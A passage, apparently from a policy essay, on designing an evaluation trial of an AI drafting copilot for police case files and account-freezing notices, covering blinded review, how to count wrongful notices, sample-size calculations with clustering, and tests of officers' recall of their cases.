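| Review time | Active minutes spent by officers, supervisors and disclosure staff | Software may count a file left open as work |

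Hiding the source of a file may be difficult. American supervisors couldn't tell which reports AI had helped to write, but Walley and Glasspoole-Bird found ADA's language easy to recognise. To hide it, an assistant could first convert every file into a plain list of facts, offences and supporting documents for the prosecutors to mark. A second group could then judge whether the original files were readable.

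The trial has to follow every complaint, including those that never become an FIR. If the copilot makes registration easier, stations using it will register more weak or difficult cases, and their recovery and conviction rates may fall even if the police are doing better work. Officers with a copilot may also send more notices, so researchers should count wrongful notices per complaint as well as per notice. For example, if officers using templates send 10 notices per complaint and 2 per cent are wrong, while officers with a copilot send 40 and 1 per cent are wrong, the copilot halves the error rate per notice but doubles the number of wrongful notices per complaint, from 0.2 to 0.4.

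Rare errors require a large trial. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 1 per cent and 2 per cent wrong notices, researchers would need about 2,300 independent notices in each group. Notices from the same station aren't independent, because they come from the same officers and the same scanner. The usual correction multiplies the number needed by:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of notices per station, and *ρ* measures how similar notices from the same station are. With 200 notices per station and a *ρ* of 0.01, the multiplier is 2.99, so each group needs about 6,900 notices. Fifty stations would supply 10,000. Checking the identifiers in all 30,000 notices at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or just under seven hours per station.

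The trial could also test officers' memory. Three months after a case, a researcher could ask the officer to explain, without the file, why the police froze each account. This would show whether officers who reviewed drafts know their cases less well than those who wrote their own.

Results on time savings and wrongful notices could be ready within a year, but court outcomes will take much longer. The researchers should therefore publish their analysis plan before the first station starts and keep following the cases after the early results are out. The state would also have to tell them whenever the vendor changes the model, because otherwise the court outcomes may concern a version that no station still uses.
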